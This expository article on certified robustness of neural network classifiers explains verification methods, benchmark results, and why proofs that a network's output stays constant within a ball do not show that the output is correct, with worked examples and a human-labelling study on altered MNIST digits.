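# Certified robustness for neural networks: what the certificates assume and where the assumptions fail

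## What a robustness certificate says

A robustness certificate is a proof that a neural network gives the same answer for every input within a set distance of a given input. Computer scientists developed such proofs because small, carefully chosen changes to an input can alter a network's answer. The proof does not establish several premises needed to conclude that the network will work correctly in use, although people often cite certificates as evidence that it will.

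Most of the networks in this field are classifiers, programs that sort inputs into a fixed list of classes. A road-sign classifier takes a photograph as a list of pixel values and returns a class such as "stop" or "yield". Engineers train it on labelled examples, then measure its accuracy, the share of right answers on a test set of labelled images not used in training.

A highly accurate network can still misclassify an input after a small change. *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs* (Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot, 2018) shows two photographs of a stop sign that look the same to a person. One is unaltered, but the other has a small computed pattern added to it, and a neural network classified that one as a yield sign. Researchers call an input altered in this way an adversarial example. An attacker who has the network can make one with little computation. The attacker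 computes which small change to each pixel raises the network's error fastest, then applies those changes.

Engineers can test a network against attacks of this kind, but a failed attack is weak evidence that the network is robust, because one that uses more computation may succeed. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) describes the history of defences as a game of cat and mouse. Training on attacked images stopped the early one-step attacks, but attacks with many steps followed. A new defence countered those until somebody broke it too. A certificate rules out every attack within one stated set of changes, including attacks that nobody has invented yet.

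### The property, stated exactly

A neural network computes its answer in layers. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) gives the standard definition. The layers between input and output consist of hidden units, also called neurons. Each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant, and passes the result z through an activation function. The most common choice is ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A ReLU unit is "on" when z is positive and passes z along unchanged. Otherwise it is "off" and outputs zero. The last layer holds one score per class. The network's answer is the class with the highest score, written argmax f(x), where f(x) is the list of scores for input x.

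Certificates commonly measure the distance between inputs in one of two ways. The L∞ norm of a change is the largest change to any single number in the input. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, making 3,072 numbers, which programmers rescale from 0–255 to 0–1. An L∞ limit of 2/255 lets all 3,072 values change at once, each by at most two of the 255 steps. Changing them all by two steps gives an L2 distance of about 0.43, but an L2 limit of that size would also let a single value change by about 110 steps if the rest stayed the same.

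The ball of radius ε around x is the set of all inputs within distance ε of x. (Under the L∞ norm it is really a box, but the name has stuck.) Local robustness at x with radius ε is then this property:

for all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε: argmax f(x′) = argmax f(x)

A certificate proves that formula for one network, one input x and one radius ε. The formula compares the network's predictions only with each other, not with the image's true label. Benchmarks use a stricter version. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) puts the true label y on the right-hand side, so the network's prediction must be constant over the ball and correct at its centre. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs for which a verifier, a program that searches for such proofs, proves this stricter property at a stated radius. Researchers report it alongside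 standard accuracy, the accuracy on unaltered test images.

In practice, a verifier works with margins. The margin of class y over a rival class i is the score of y minus the score of i. If the smallest margin over all rivals and all inputs in the ball is positive, the predicted class cannot change within the ball. The verifier does not need to compute this smallest margin exactly, because proving a positive lower bound on it is enough.

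### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a network with a single number x as its input and three hidden units:

- h1 = ReLU(x + 5)
- h2 = ReLU(x + 1)
- h3 = ReLU(10x − 6)

The score is s = h1 − 2·h3. The network also computes h2 but gives it an output weight of zero, so h2 never affects the score. The class is A if s > 0 and B otherwise.

At x = 0 the units have the values 5, 1 and 0, the score is 5, and the class is A. Does the class stay A for every input within 0.5 of zero? With one input number the L∞ and L2 distances coincide, so the ball is just the stretch from −0.5 to 0.5. Carry the two ends of that stretch through the formulas:

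| Unit | Range before ReLU | Range after ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| h1 | 4.5 to 5.5 | 4.5 to 5.5 |
| h2 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| h3 | −11 to −1 | 0 |

Since h3 is 0 throughout the ball, s lies between 4.5 and 5.5. Because s is always positive there, a few sums are enough to certify class A at x = 0 with radius 0.5, even though the ball contains infinitely many inputs.

This method is called interval bound propagation. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, describes it as the incomplete verifier that needs the least computation. An incomplete verifier can fail to certify an input even when the class is the same throughout the ball. This happens at radius 0.84, where h1 ranges from 4.16 to 5.84 and h3 from 0 to 2.4. The lowest score these ranges allow is 4.16 − 2 × 2.4 = −0.64, so the method cannot certify the input. This bound is too low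 because it combines the smallest h1, which occurs at x = −0.84, with the largest h3, which occurs at x = 0.84, and no single input produces both.

Splitting the problem at x = 0.6, where h3 switches on, fixes this. From −0.84 to 0.6, h3 is 0 and the score is x + 5, which never drops below 4.16. From 0.6 to 0.84, the score is (x + 5) − 2(10x − 6) = 17 − 19x, which falls from 5.6 to 1.04. The score stays positive on both pieces, so class A holds at radius 0.84 after all. The class flips where 17 − 19x reaches zero, at x = 17/19, or about 0.895. Local robustness therefore fails at radius 0.9, with x = 0.9 as a counterexample, since the score there is 5.9 − 6 = −0.1.

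A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete if it can prove every true property, given enough time. Interval bounds are sound, because the true score always lies inside the computed range, but incomplete, because the range can be too wide. Branch and bound, which combines bounding with splitting, is sound and complete.

Complete verification can take a lot of computation. In the ball of radius 0.84, h3 is an unstable unit, meaning that it is on for some inputs in the ball and off for others. Each unstable unit can double the number of cases to check, and a realistic network may have thousands of them. The problem is NP-complete, and the worst-case running time of known complete methods grows exponentially with network size. People therefore run complete verifiers with a time limit, and a run ends with a proof, a counterexample or a timeout. Randomised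 smoothing, which takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of the input, avoids this search and gives a guarantee that holds with high probability.

### How far certification reaches in 2026

A network can withstand attacks on most images even when a verifier can certify very few of them. De Palma used adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images, on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ radius of 2/255. The network classified 88.23% of the ordinary test images correctly, and 73.26% when they were attacked with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. A branch-and-bound verifier with up to 600 seconds per image then certified 1.2% of the first 500 test images. The network may well be robust on many of the others, where the attacks failed but the verifier could not prove robustness.

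Certified training narrows this gap by changing the network. It calculates bounds like those above during training and adjusts the network to keep the lower bound on its margins high. The resulting networks are practical to verify but have lower standard accuracy. De Palma trained a second network this way, partly to imitate the first. It reached 81.55% standard accuracy, almost seven points below the first, and 64.4% certified accuracy on the same 500 images.

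*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gives the most useful recent figures, from an annual contest between verifiers. Its Challenging Certified Training benchmark uses six image classifiers trained with certified training. For each classifier, the complete verifier α,β-CROWN tried to prove robustness on 10,000 test images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. TinyImageNet has 200 classes and images of 64 × 64 pixels. CNN-7 is a seven-layer network, and the wide version has more units per layer.

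| Test set and L∞ radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

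The best of these networks on CIFAR-10 is provably robust on about two in three images when each colour value can change by at most two steps out of 255. At eight steps, the share drops to about one in three, and the network also misclassifies more than 40% of unaltered images.

Because of the timeouts, the table gives only a range for the true share of robust, correctly classified images. In the first row, that range runs from 66.04%, if every timed-out image has a counterexample, to 72.62%, if none does. For the wide network in the second row, it runs from 60.28% to 74.61%. The wide network may therefore be the more robust of the two despite its lower certified accuracy; the table shows only that it was harder to certify with α,β-CROWN. At 8/255, the timeouts leave little uncertainty. The first network there cannot exceed 36.83%, so its low certified accuracy is due to the network itself,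 and a faster verifier would hardly raise it.

Other work gives similar results. De Palma's best method certified 64.43% of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255, 35.05% at 8/255, and 27.61% of TinyImageNet images at 1/255. On ImageNet shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels, a harder task, it certified 14.12% at 1/255. These figures are averages over several training runs, using the full test sets. Kaulen and colleagues compared four training methods after thoroughly tuning each, and concluded that progress has stalled at 8/255, where plain interval-bound training, the oldest of the four, is still competitive. These results are all for ReLU networks. De Palma notes that Lipschitz networks, which have a built-in limit on how fast their outputs can change, do better at 8/255.

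Published figures are probably also somewhat too high, because researchers commonly choose their training settings based on test-set results. Kaulen and colleagues call this practice "clearly problematic". When they used separate images to choose the settings, every method they checked gave worse trade-offs between standard and certified accuracy on the test set.

### How the question arose

The first verifier for neural networks proved bounds on a network's output, which is a different property from robustness. In *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (2010), Pulina and Tacchella studied a network with three hidden units that uses the six joint angles of an industrial robot arm to predict the position of its tip along one axis. They wanted to prove that the prediction stays within fixed limits for every permitted combination of angles. To their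 knowledge, nobody had applied formal verification to a learned function of this kind before.

The tool NeVer replaces the smooth activation curve of each hidden unit with a staircase of boxes that encloses it. If the boxed version of the network stays within the limits, so does the real one. If a solver finds an input that takes the boxed version outside the limits, NeVer runs the real network on that input. If the real network also violates the limits, the search ends; otherwise, NeVer shrinks the boxes and tries again.

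The training data covered arm positions from −0.35 to 0.35 metres, and the estimated typical error on new inputs was 2.4 centimetres. But NeVer found inputs for which the network predicted positions outside the range −0.55 to 0.55 metres. The tightest limits it could prove were ±0.575 metres, about 64% wider than intended. At one input it found, the network predicted 0.484 metres where the simulator gave 0.17, an error about 13 times the typical estimate.

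Computing time was also a problem from the start. In Pulina and Tacchella's tests on a network with three hidden units, making the boxes a hundred times finer on one of the easier checks increased the solver's time from 0.13 seconds to about 27 hours.

By 2017, adversarial examples had shifted attention from proving limits on a network's output to proving that its class stays constant. That year, Goodfellow and Papernot explained in the blog post *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* why testing is not enough for security. Finding n inputs that cause failure shows that at least n exist, but a defender needs an upper bound, which only verification can supply. The post describes Pulina and Tacchella's tool as the first to prove that a network's class is constant across a neighbourhood, but that is not quite what the tool did. A year later, in their article with McDaniel,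 Goodfellow and Papernot instead credited a verifier by Xiaowei Huang and colleagues.

The lasting part of the post is its account of what the new proofs left out. Huang's verifier scaled to large image classifiers partly by assuming that only some of the hidden units are relevant to a given input. It could therefore miss an adversarial example that works through one of the other units, so its guarantee was not absolute. Verifiers also prove only that the predicted class is constant inside a small ball around an input. They use a small ball because people agree that everything in a small enough ball belongs to one class, but Goodfellow and Papernot called the choice "somewhat arbitrary and conservative". The full region that shares a class is presumably larger and has an irregular shape that nobody knows how to specify. Nor can anyone list in advance all the inputs that would need such a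 proof.

### From "certified" to "will classify correctly"

Cullen and colleagues point out that a certificate bounds the distance to the nearest input that the network classifies differently, but does not show whether the network's original classification is correct. A verifier can certify an image that the network gets wrong, and even an image that an attacker has already altered.

Suppose a network in use receives an input x′. To conclude from certificates issued beforehand that the network will classify x′ correctly, we need five premises.

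1. The neighbourhood has one true label. The true label is the class that the task assigns to an input, usually as people would judge it, whatever the network outputs. If people would put x = 0.4 in class B, the certificate for the three-unit network guarantees a wrong answer there.
2. The inputs met in use fall inside certified neighbourhoods, and the network is right at the centres of those neighbourhoods. The certificate at x = 0 with radius 0.5 gives no assurance about x = 3.
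3. The proof covered every hidden unit that matters. In the three-unit network a verifier can always leave out h2. Leaving out h3 does no harm at radius 0.5, but at radius 0.9 it would hide the change of class.
4. The running network is the one that the verifier analysed. Proofs often treat the network's arithmetic as exact, while computers round nearly every number they handle.
5. The verifier made no mistake. It is a piece of software too, and a bug in it can produce a certificate for a property that is false.

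## Constant output and correct output

Researchers use the word "robust" both for a classifier that gives the same answer throughout a ball around an input and for one that gives the correct answer at every point in the ball. Certificates prove that the output is constant, but whether it is also correct depends on the assumption that every point in the ball has the same true label.

### Two risks that differ by one letter

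*On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) defines each property through a risk, the probability that a randomly drawn input x has a failure somewhere in B(x), the ball of radius ε around it. The classifier's prediction for x is h(x), and the true label is c(x).

- Constant-in-the-ball risk: the probability that some z in B(x) has h(z) ≠ c(x)
- Exact-in-the-ball risk: the probability that some z in B(x) has h(z) ≠ c(z)

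A classifier is constant in the ball if it gives the centre's true label at every point, and exact if it gives each point's own true label, even where that differs from the centre's.

Certified accuracy follows the constant-in-the-ball definition, so if a verifier certifies 64% of a test set, the constant-in-the-ball risk on that set is at most 36%. The exact-in-the-ball risk could be higher or lower.

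Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, use other names for these definitions and add the one that ignores true labels altogether:

| Diochnos and colleagues' name | A point z in B(x) is a failure if | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | h(z) ≠ h(x) | Failure of local robustness |
| Corrupted instance | h(z) ≠ c(x) | Constant-in-the-ball failure |
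| Error region | h(z) ≠ c(z) | Exact-in-the-ball failure |

Liu (2026) gives the same three definitions in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* and warns that authors who confuse them can seem to disagree when they do not.

Suppose c(z) = c(x) for every z in B(x). Then h(z) ≠ c(x) at exactly the points z in B(x) where h(z) ≠ c(z), so x has a failure under both definitions or under neither. If this condition, which Diochnos and colleagues call "truth proximity", holds for every input, the two risks are equal. If the classifier is also correct at every centre, prediction change gives the same result.

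If the true label changes within the balls around some inputs, the two risks can differ by at most the share of such inputs. At each of these inputs, every classifier fails at least one of the definitions, because an output that is correct throughout the ball must change where the true label does.

### How the definitions part

The three-unit network outputs class A for every input from −1 up to about 0.895, and B from there to 1. Suppose the true class is A for inputs up to and including 0, and B above 0. The certificate at x = 0 with radius 0.5 is valid, and the network classifies x = 0 correctly, but it misclassifies every input in the half of the ball above 0.

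A perfect classifier for this task switches class exactly at 0. It correctly outputs B at x = 0.1 and A at x = −0.1. These points are 0.2 apart, so each lies in the ball of radius 0.5 around the other, and both fail the requirement that the output be constant within the ball.

Now let the inputs fall evenly between −1 and 1, and set the radius to 0.6:

| Classifier | Error on unaltered inputs | Constant-in-the-ball risk | Exact-in-the-ball risk |
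|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect, switches at 0 | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Switches at 0.3 | 15% | 60% | 75% |
| Three-unit network | 45% | 50% | 80% |

Under constant-in-the-ball risk, the network scores better than the perfect classifier, and the perfect classifier scores the same as one that mislabels 15% of inputs. The radius here is deliberately large. At a radius of 0.1, the perfect classifier's constant-in-the-ball risk is only 10%.

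The same reversal can happen when a single bit changes. In *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (Gourdeau, 2023), the inputs are strings of n bits, and the ball around a string contains every string an attacker can reach by flipping up to a set number of bits. Many of the results concern monotone conjunctions, which are rules that answer "yes" when certain bits are all 1. For example, the rule might be "bits 1, 2 and 3 are all 1", with random input strings and an attacker who can flip one bit. A perfect classifier then has a constant-in-the-ball risk of 50%, because half of all strings have at least two of those bits set to 1, and one flip can change the right answer for those strings. A classifier that always answers "no" has a risk of 12.5%. Gourdeau proves that "always no" has a lower risk than the perfect classifier for every rule of this kind.

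Ordinary training can cause mistakes in the other direction. Diochnos and colleagues consider a learned rule that includes many bits the true rule does not. If the learned rule requires 100 bits to be 1, an attacker needs about 50 flips on average to change its output on a random string, so it looks very robust. But if the true rule requires only four bits, at most five flips take any string to a point where the learned rule is wrong, because the attacker changes the correct output while the learned rule still outputs "no".

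### What the choice changes in learning theory

Learning theorists ask how many labelled examples a learner needs to find, with high probability, a classifier with a small error. This number depends on the concept class, the set of rules that could be the true one. In the standard framework, probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a result is distribution-free if it holds for every input distribution.

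Under the exact-in-the-ball definition, Gourdeau and colleagues prove that distribution-free robust learning is impossible for every non-trivial concept class. A trivial class contains either a single rule or two rules that disagree on every input. The theorem assumes that the learner gets only random labelled examples, at most polynomially many in n. It holds even if the attacker can flip only one bit, and even if the learner has unlimited computing power and may output a classifier from outside the concept class.

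A small example shows why. One rule copies the first bit of the input, another copies the second, and the two bits are always equal in the chosen distribution. A learner can't tell the rules apart from any sample, but this doesn't affect ordinary error, because either rule has zero error on this distribution. If an attacker flips one of the two bits, however, the rules disagree, and any classifier must be wrong under one of them. Its exact-in-the-ball risks under the two rules add up to at least 100%, so at least one is 50% or more, however many examples the learner has seen.

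Gourdeau calls the distribution behind the general theorem "quite unnatural". More natural distributions allow some learning, but only against weak attackers. In log-Lipschitz distributions, for example, two strings that differ in one bit have probabilities within a constant factor of each other. Gourdeau and colleagues prove that a learner can robustly learn monotone conjunctions under these distributions if the attacker flips at most on the order of log n bits. Gourdeau's thesis extends this result to decision lists, which are chains of if-then rules whose conditions each involve a fixed number of bits.

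When the attacker may flip more than log n bits, polynomially many examples are not enough to learn conjunctions robustly, even if every string is equally likely. For example, two rules might each require 40 bits to be 1, with no bits in common. A random string satisfies each rule with a probability of about one in a trillion, so practically every sample contains only "no" answers and fits both rules. Yet from almost half of all strings, an attacker with 20 flips can reach a string on which the rules give different answers. In general, the minimum number of examples grows exponentially with the number of bits the attacker may flip.

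Extra information helps only if it covers the whole ball. Gourdeau shows that letting the learner query the true labels of individual points near its examples does not remove the exponential growth. An oracle does work if it checks whether the learner's classifier matches the true rule throughout a region around an example, and returns a counterexample if it does not. The region must be as large as the attacker's ball, because with a smaller one distribution-free learning is still impossible for a wide variety of concept classes. Such an oracle would amount to a verifier with access to the true label everywhere.

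Diochnos and colleagues give a limit on robustness that holds however the classifier is trained. If inputs are uniformly random strings of 10,000 bits and a classifier has an error of 1%, an attacker who flips about 117 bits can move half of all inputs to points the classifier gets wrong. They note that such bounds do not cover the distributions that produce images or speech.

Results for the constant-in-the-ball definition are far more favourable, and two papers from 2026 nearly complete them. Both papers measure the size of a concept class by its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, proves that when some rule in the class has zero constant-in-the-ball risk, the number of examples needed grows only in proportion to the VC dimension. The best earlier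 bound was exponential. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, independently prove the same result and also find the optimal rate when no rule has zero risk. In both cases, robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning, up to a constant factor, whatever set of changes the attacker can choose from.

Both methods train many classifiers on random parts of the data and take a majority vote. In Hanneke and Shaeiri's version, each part keeps every example with probability one half, and the learner picks the classifier with the fewest failures over the balls around the kept examples. Suppose first that some classifier has no failures. If the vote without a certain example fails at a point z in that example's ball, at least half of the classifiers trained without the example are wrong at z, while every classifier trained with it is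 right at z. The errors at such points thus reveal which examples each part left out. A class of low VC dimension d cannot produce enough different patterns of error for this to happen often. When each example is left out in turn, the vote fails on at most 60d of them, however large the sample.

These theorems are consistent with the impossibility result because, under the constant-in-the-ball definition, a training example's label also fixes the required answer for its whole ball. The learner therefore has the information it needs about points an attacker might choose. The guarantee is also relative to the best rule in the class. In the example with two copied bits, flipping one bit changes the output of any rule that copies a bit, so every such rule has a constant-in-the-ball risk of 100%. Hanneke and Shaeiri's theorem still holds there, but any output would satisfy its guarantee.

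### Why researchers use the constant-in-the-ball definition anyway

The main reason is that a verifier can check for a constant-in-the-ball failure with only the classifier and the label of one test image. An exact-in-the-ball check needs the true label of every point in the ball, and nobody has a formula for those labels when the inputs are photographs. Liu prefers the corrupted-instance definition for this reason. Gourdeau and colleagues chose the exact-in-the-ball definition for their theory, but they also concluded that requiring a classifier to be correct in an entire ball may be too much.

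The definition is also harmless where classes lie far apart. Gourdeau suggests that this generally holds for CIFAR-10, where boats look nothing like dogs, but not always for handwritten digits, where a few strokes turn a 3 into an 8. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* reports that real image datasets are separated, and argues that a classifier should therefore be able to achieve both accuracy and robustness on them. The separation is good evidence that keeping the output constant around these images need not reduce accuracy on them. It is weaker evidence that the constant output is correct, because the distance between two images does not show where people would change the label as one is gradually turned into the other.

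Where classes meet, a definition of robustness that requires constant output counts a correct change in prediction as a failure, and training to satisfy it can move a classifier's decision boundary away from the correct one. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* attributes the trade-off between robustness and accuracy partly to this definition. It proposes replacing local invariance with local equivariance, under which a prediction should change along with the true label.

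One repair is to ignore any change to the input that alters the true label. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) does this, using a reference classifier's output as the true label, and *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) likewise counts a change as adversarial only if it preserves the true label. A perfect classifier then has no failures. But the three-unit network also passes at x = 0, although it is wrong on half of the ball, because all its mistakes are at points where the true label has changed.

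### Fitting the radius to the data

Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, argue that the problem is using one radius for all inputs. They define the margin rate of a distribution as the share of inputs within distance r of a point where the most accurate possible classifier changes its output. If that share is at most 1%, the most accurate classifier has a constant-in-the-ball risk within one percentage point of the lowest possible. The classifier with the lowest such risk is then also within one point of the best possible accuracy.

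A slightly larger radius can make a constant classifier optimal for robust risk. Suppose half of the inputs sit at 0 and belong to class A, and the other half sit at 1 and belong to class B. For any radius below 0.5, a classifier that switches from A to B halfway between them has no robust failures. Just above 0.5, the balls around the two points overlap, so every classifier fails on at least half of the inputs. Always answering A then achieves the lowest possible robust risk, even though it misclassifies half of the inputs. Chowdhury and Urner prove that the classifiers with the lowest ordinary error and the lowest robust risk can disagree on half of all inputs in this way, even when the classes are cleanly separated.

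Their alternative, the adaptive robust loss, uses the largest ball around each input on which the most accurate classifier is constant. A classifier fails at an input if it gives the wrong label there or if its output changes inside that ball. In the one-dimensional task, the ball has radius 0.1 at x = 0.1 and 0.9 at x = 0.9, and the perfect classifier has no failures.

Taken literally, the definition is very strict. A classifier that switches at 0.001 instead of 0 is wrong on 0.05% of inputs but fails the definition on half of them, because its constant region falls 0.001 short for every input in class B. The loss also depends on the most accurate classifier, which nobody has. Chowdhury and Urner propose a version that uses only labelled data. It measures the distance from each example to the nearest one with a different label, and requires constant output within a fixed fraction of that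 distance. If the fraction is at most one half, the balls around examples with different labels never overlap. With a fraction of one half and plenty of data, the same classifier fails on about 0.1% of inputs.

Chowdhury and Urner prove that a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training point, still approaches zero error when trained on points drawn from these balls, provided each input has one definite label. The number of examples their theorem requires grows exponentially with the input dimension, so the theorem offers no practical assurance for images. They extended the argument in *Robustness Should Not Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2022). *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (2021) takes a similar approach, requiring the best possible accuracy first and then as much robustness as that accuracy allows.

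A verifier could certify each test image at its own radius without any new mathematics, but choosing the radius is difficult. A nearby image with a different label shows that the true label changes somewhere between the two images, but the change may come well before the halfway point, and locating it takes human judges.

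## Neighbourhoods that contain more than one true class

A certificate shows that a network is right throughout a ball only if the whole ball has one true label. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) ran the main test of this premise in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They altered images of handwritten digits by no more than a certified radius, and people who were asked to read the altered images often saw a different digit. A network with a valid certificate must give such an image the same label as the original, so it misclassifies it.

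### Two ways to fail inside a ball

Tramèr and colleagues represent human judgement by a labelling oracle O, a function that gives each input its true label, or marks it as unlabelable if people would see none of the classes in it. Let f be the classifier and x an input that it classifies correctly.

- A sensitivity adversarial example is an input x* within distance ε of x for which f(x*) ≠ f(x). The definition takes for granted that O(x*) = O(x).
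- An invariance adversarial example is an input x* within distance ε of x for which f(x*) = f(x), although O(x*) ≠ O(x) and O(x*) is one of the classes.

The altered stop sign that a network classified as a yield sign is a sensitivity adversarial example. If somebody repainted the stop sign as a yield sign and the network still classified it as a stop sign, that would be an invariance adversarial example. Local robustness rules out every change of prediction in the ball, so it guarantees an invariance adversarial example wherever the true label changes there.

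The term comes from *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018), which allows changes of any size to the input. Tramèr and colleagues added the limit ε because the attack is trivial without it. Given an image of an 8, an attacker could submit an image of another digit that the network misreads as an 8.

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the study, showed that one defect can cause both failures. The task has two classes of points in 500 dimensions, one at distance 1 from the origin and the other at distance 1.3. The classifier measures this distance but leaves out 10 of the 500 coordinates. It still classifies almost every test point correctly, because those 10 coordinates contribute little to a random point's distance from the origin.

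An attacker can move a point along the outer sphere, so that the ignored coordinates make up more of its length, until the classifier switches to "inner". The true label has not changed, so this is a sensitivity adversarial example. The attacker can also start with a point on the inner sphere and increase its ignored coordinates until it reaches the outer sphere. The classifier still predicts "inner" although the true label is now "outer", so this is an invariance adversarial example. Moving a point along the inner sphere never changes the classifier's prediction, so a search for changed predictions there would miss the defect.

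### Why a single radius leaves one failure or the other

Tramèr and colleagues call a distance measure aligned with the oracle if every input is closer to all inputs that share its true label than to any input with a different label. Otherwise the distance and the oracle are misaligned.

Ordinary distance is misaligned with the true classes even in very simple tasks. Suppose a one-dimensional task has true class A for inputs up to 0 and B for inputs above 0. The input −0.1 belongs to A, but it is closer to 0.1, which belongs to B, than to −0.9, which belongs to A. The distances are 0.2 and 0.8.

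Let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change that moves x into another class. Under misalignment, some input x₁ has the same true label as x but lies further than ε*(x) from it. If the certified radius is smaller than ε*(x), the certificate does not cover x₁, and the network may misclassify it. If the radius is larger than ε*(x), the ball contains an input with a different true label, which the network misclassifies. In the example, a radius of 0.05 around −0.1 gives no assurance about −0.9. A radius of 0.8 covers −0.9 but also requires the answer A for every input up to 0.7.

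One reason to prefer small radii is that a certified network must be wrong somewhere inside the ball if the radius is too large, whereas if the radius is too small, the network may be wrong outside the ball but isn't necessarily.

An aligned distance would avoid the dilemma, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that building one is as hard as building a perfect classifier. If we had an aligned distance, we could keep one labelled example of each class and give every new input the class of the nearest example. By the definition of alignment, the nearest example always has the right label, so this classifier would never make a mistake. Ten labelled images would be enough to classify every handwritten digit. Conversely, a perfect classifier gives us an aligned distance, which is 0 between two inputs of the same class and 1 between two inputs of different classes.

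This lemma concerns a distance that correctly separates all inputs by class, however far apart they are. A certificate requires only that the true label stay the same within one small ball. Experiments are needed to determine whether the radii in common use meet that condition.

### Changing the digit

The experiment used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Each image has 28 × 28 greyscale pixels with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image task on which researchers had made networks robust at large radii. At an L∞ radius of 0.4, every pixel can change by up to 102 of the 255 steps between black and white. At 0.5, the ball around every image would contain the same uniform grey image.

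The experiment used 100 random test images. For each one, a program took training images of other digits and made variants by rotating them by up to 20 degrees, shifting them by up to 6 pixels, shearing them by up to 20% and resizing them by up to 50%. These changes should not alter which digit an image shows. The program then found the variant closest to the test image and moved each pixel of the test image towards that variant, by at most the chosen radius. Some target digits gave more convincing results than others so, for example, the program always turned a 1 into a 7 or a 4.

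A second attack used the L0 norm, which counts how many pixels change. The program grouped the differing pixels into clusters and copied only some of the clusters into the test image. It picked the most convincing result using a generative model that scored how likely each image was as an example of the new digit. The successful images differed from the originals in 26 of the 784 pixels on average.

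Neither attack used the networks under study. One of the researchers also altered 50 test images by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit.

Forty judges then labelled 100 images each, half of which were unaltered. An alteration counted as a success if at least 70% of the judges gave the image the same new label. The judges were careful, since all of them agreed on the label for 98 of the 100 unaltered images, and more than 90% agreed on each of the other two.

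| Alteration | Share of images with a new label |
|---|---|
| L0, automated | 55% |
| L∞ 0.3, automated | 21% |
| L∞ 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| L∞ 0.4, automated | 37% |
| L∞ 0.4, by hand | 88% |

These figures are minimum estimates of how many balls contain more than one class, because failing to find a second class in a ball does not show that the label is constant. At 0.4, the program missed most of the class changes that a person with an image editor could find. The 88% comes from only 50 images, and sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 76% to 94%.

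### A certified network on the altered digits

In 2019, Huan Zhang and colleagues trained a network with a certified accuracy of 87% on MNIST at radius 0.4. Tramèr and colleagues tested it on their altered images. On the 100 images altered automatically at radius 0.4, the network gave the original label 96% of the time, roughly as its certificates would suggest, but its labels matched those of the human judges only 63% of the time. (The 63% comes from the paper's results section; its introduction gives 60%.) On the 50 images altered by hand, its labels matched the judges' 12% of the time, compared with the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits.

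The network almost never changed its answer, so it agreed with people only where they had not changed theirs. People changed their labels 37% and 88% of the time, which left agreement rates of 63% and 12% respectively. Any other network with a constant output over these balls would have scored about the same.

Combining the certified accuracy with the hand-made images measures the problem more directly. If 87% of test images have a certificate, and 88% have an image of another digit within the same radius, then at least 75% have both. For those images, the certificate proves that the network gives the same answer everywhere within the radius, so it must misclassify the image of the other digit.

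Networks without certificates had the same weakness to varying degrees. To test them, Tramèr and colleagues counted only the images that people labelled differently from the originals. An undefended network agreed with people on 51% of such images at radius 0.4. Binary-ABS, a robust model that had withstood attacks at that radius on 60% of test images, agreed on 8%. At radius 0.3, the undefended network agreed on 33%, and a network adversarially trained at 0.3 agreed on none. The samples were small, since only 21 of the 100 automated images at 0.3 met the 70% rule, but every robust network they tested did worse than the undefended one.

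They also trained a series of networks at radii from 0 to 0.4. The larger the training radius, the less often the network agreed with people on the altered images. Agreement also fell on images altered by more than the training radius, where the training no longer protected the network from attack. For example, a network trained at 0.2 classified only 6% of test images correctly under attack at 0.3, and it did worse than the undefended network on images whose true label had changed at 0.3.

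### Why the proof was correct and the conclusion false

The proof concerns only the function the certified network computes, and Tramèr and colleagues found no error in the proof. The mistake was to assume that the original label is correct for every input in the ball. How can a network ignore changes that turn one digit into another and still classify ordinary digits accurately?

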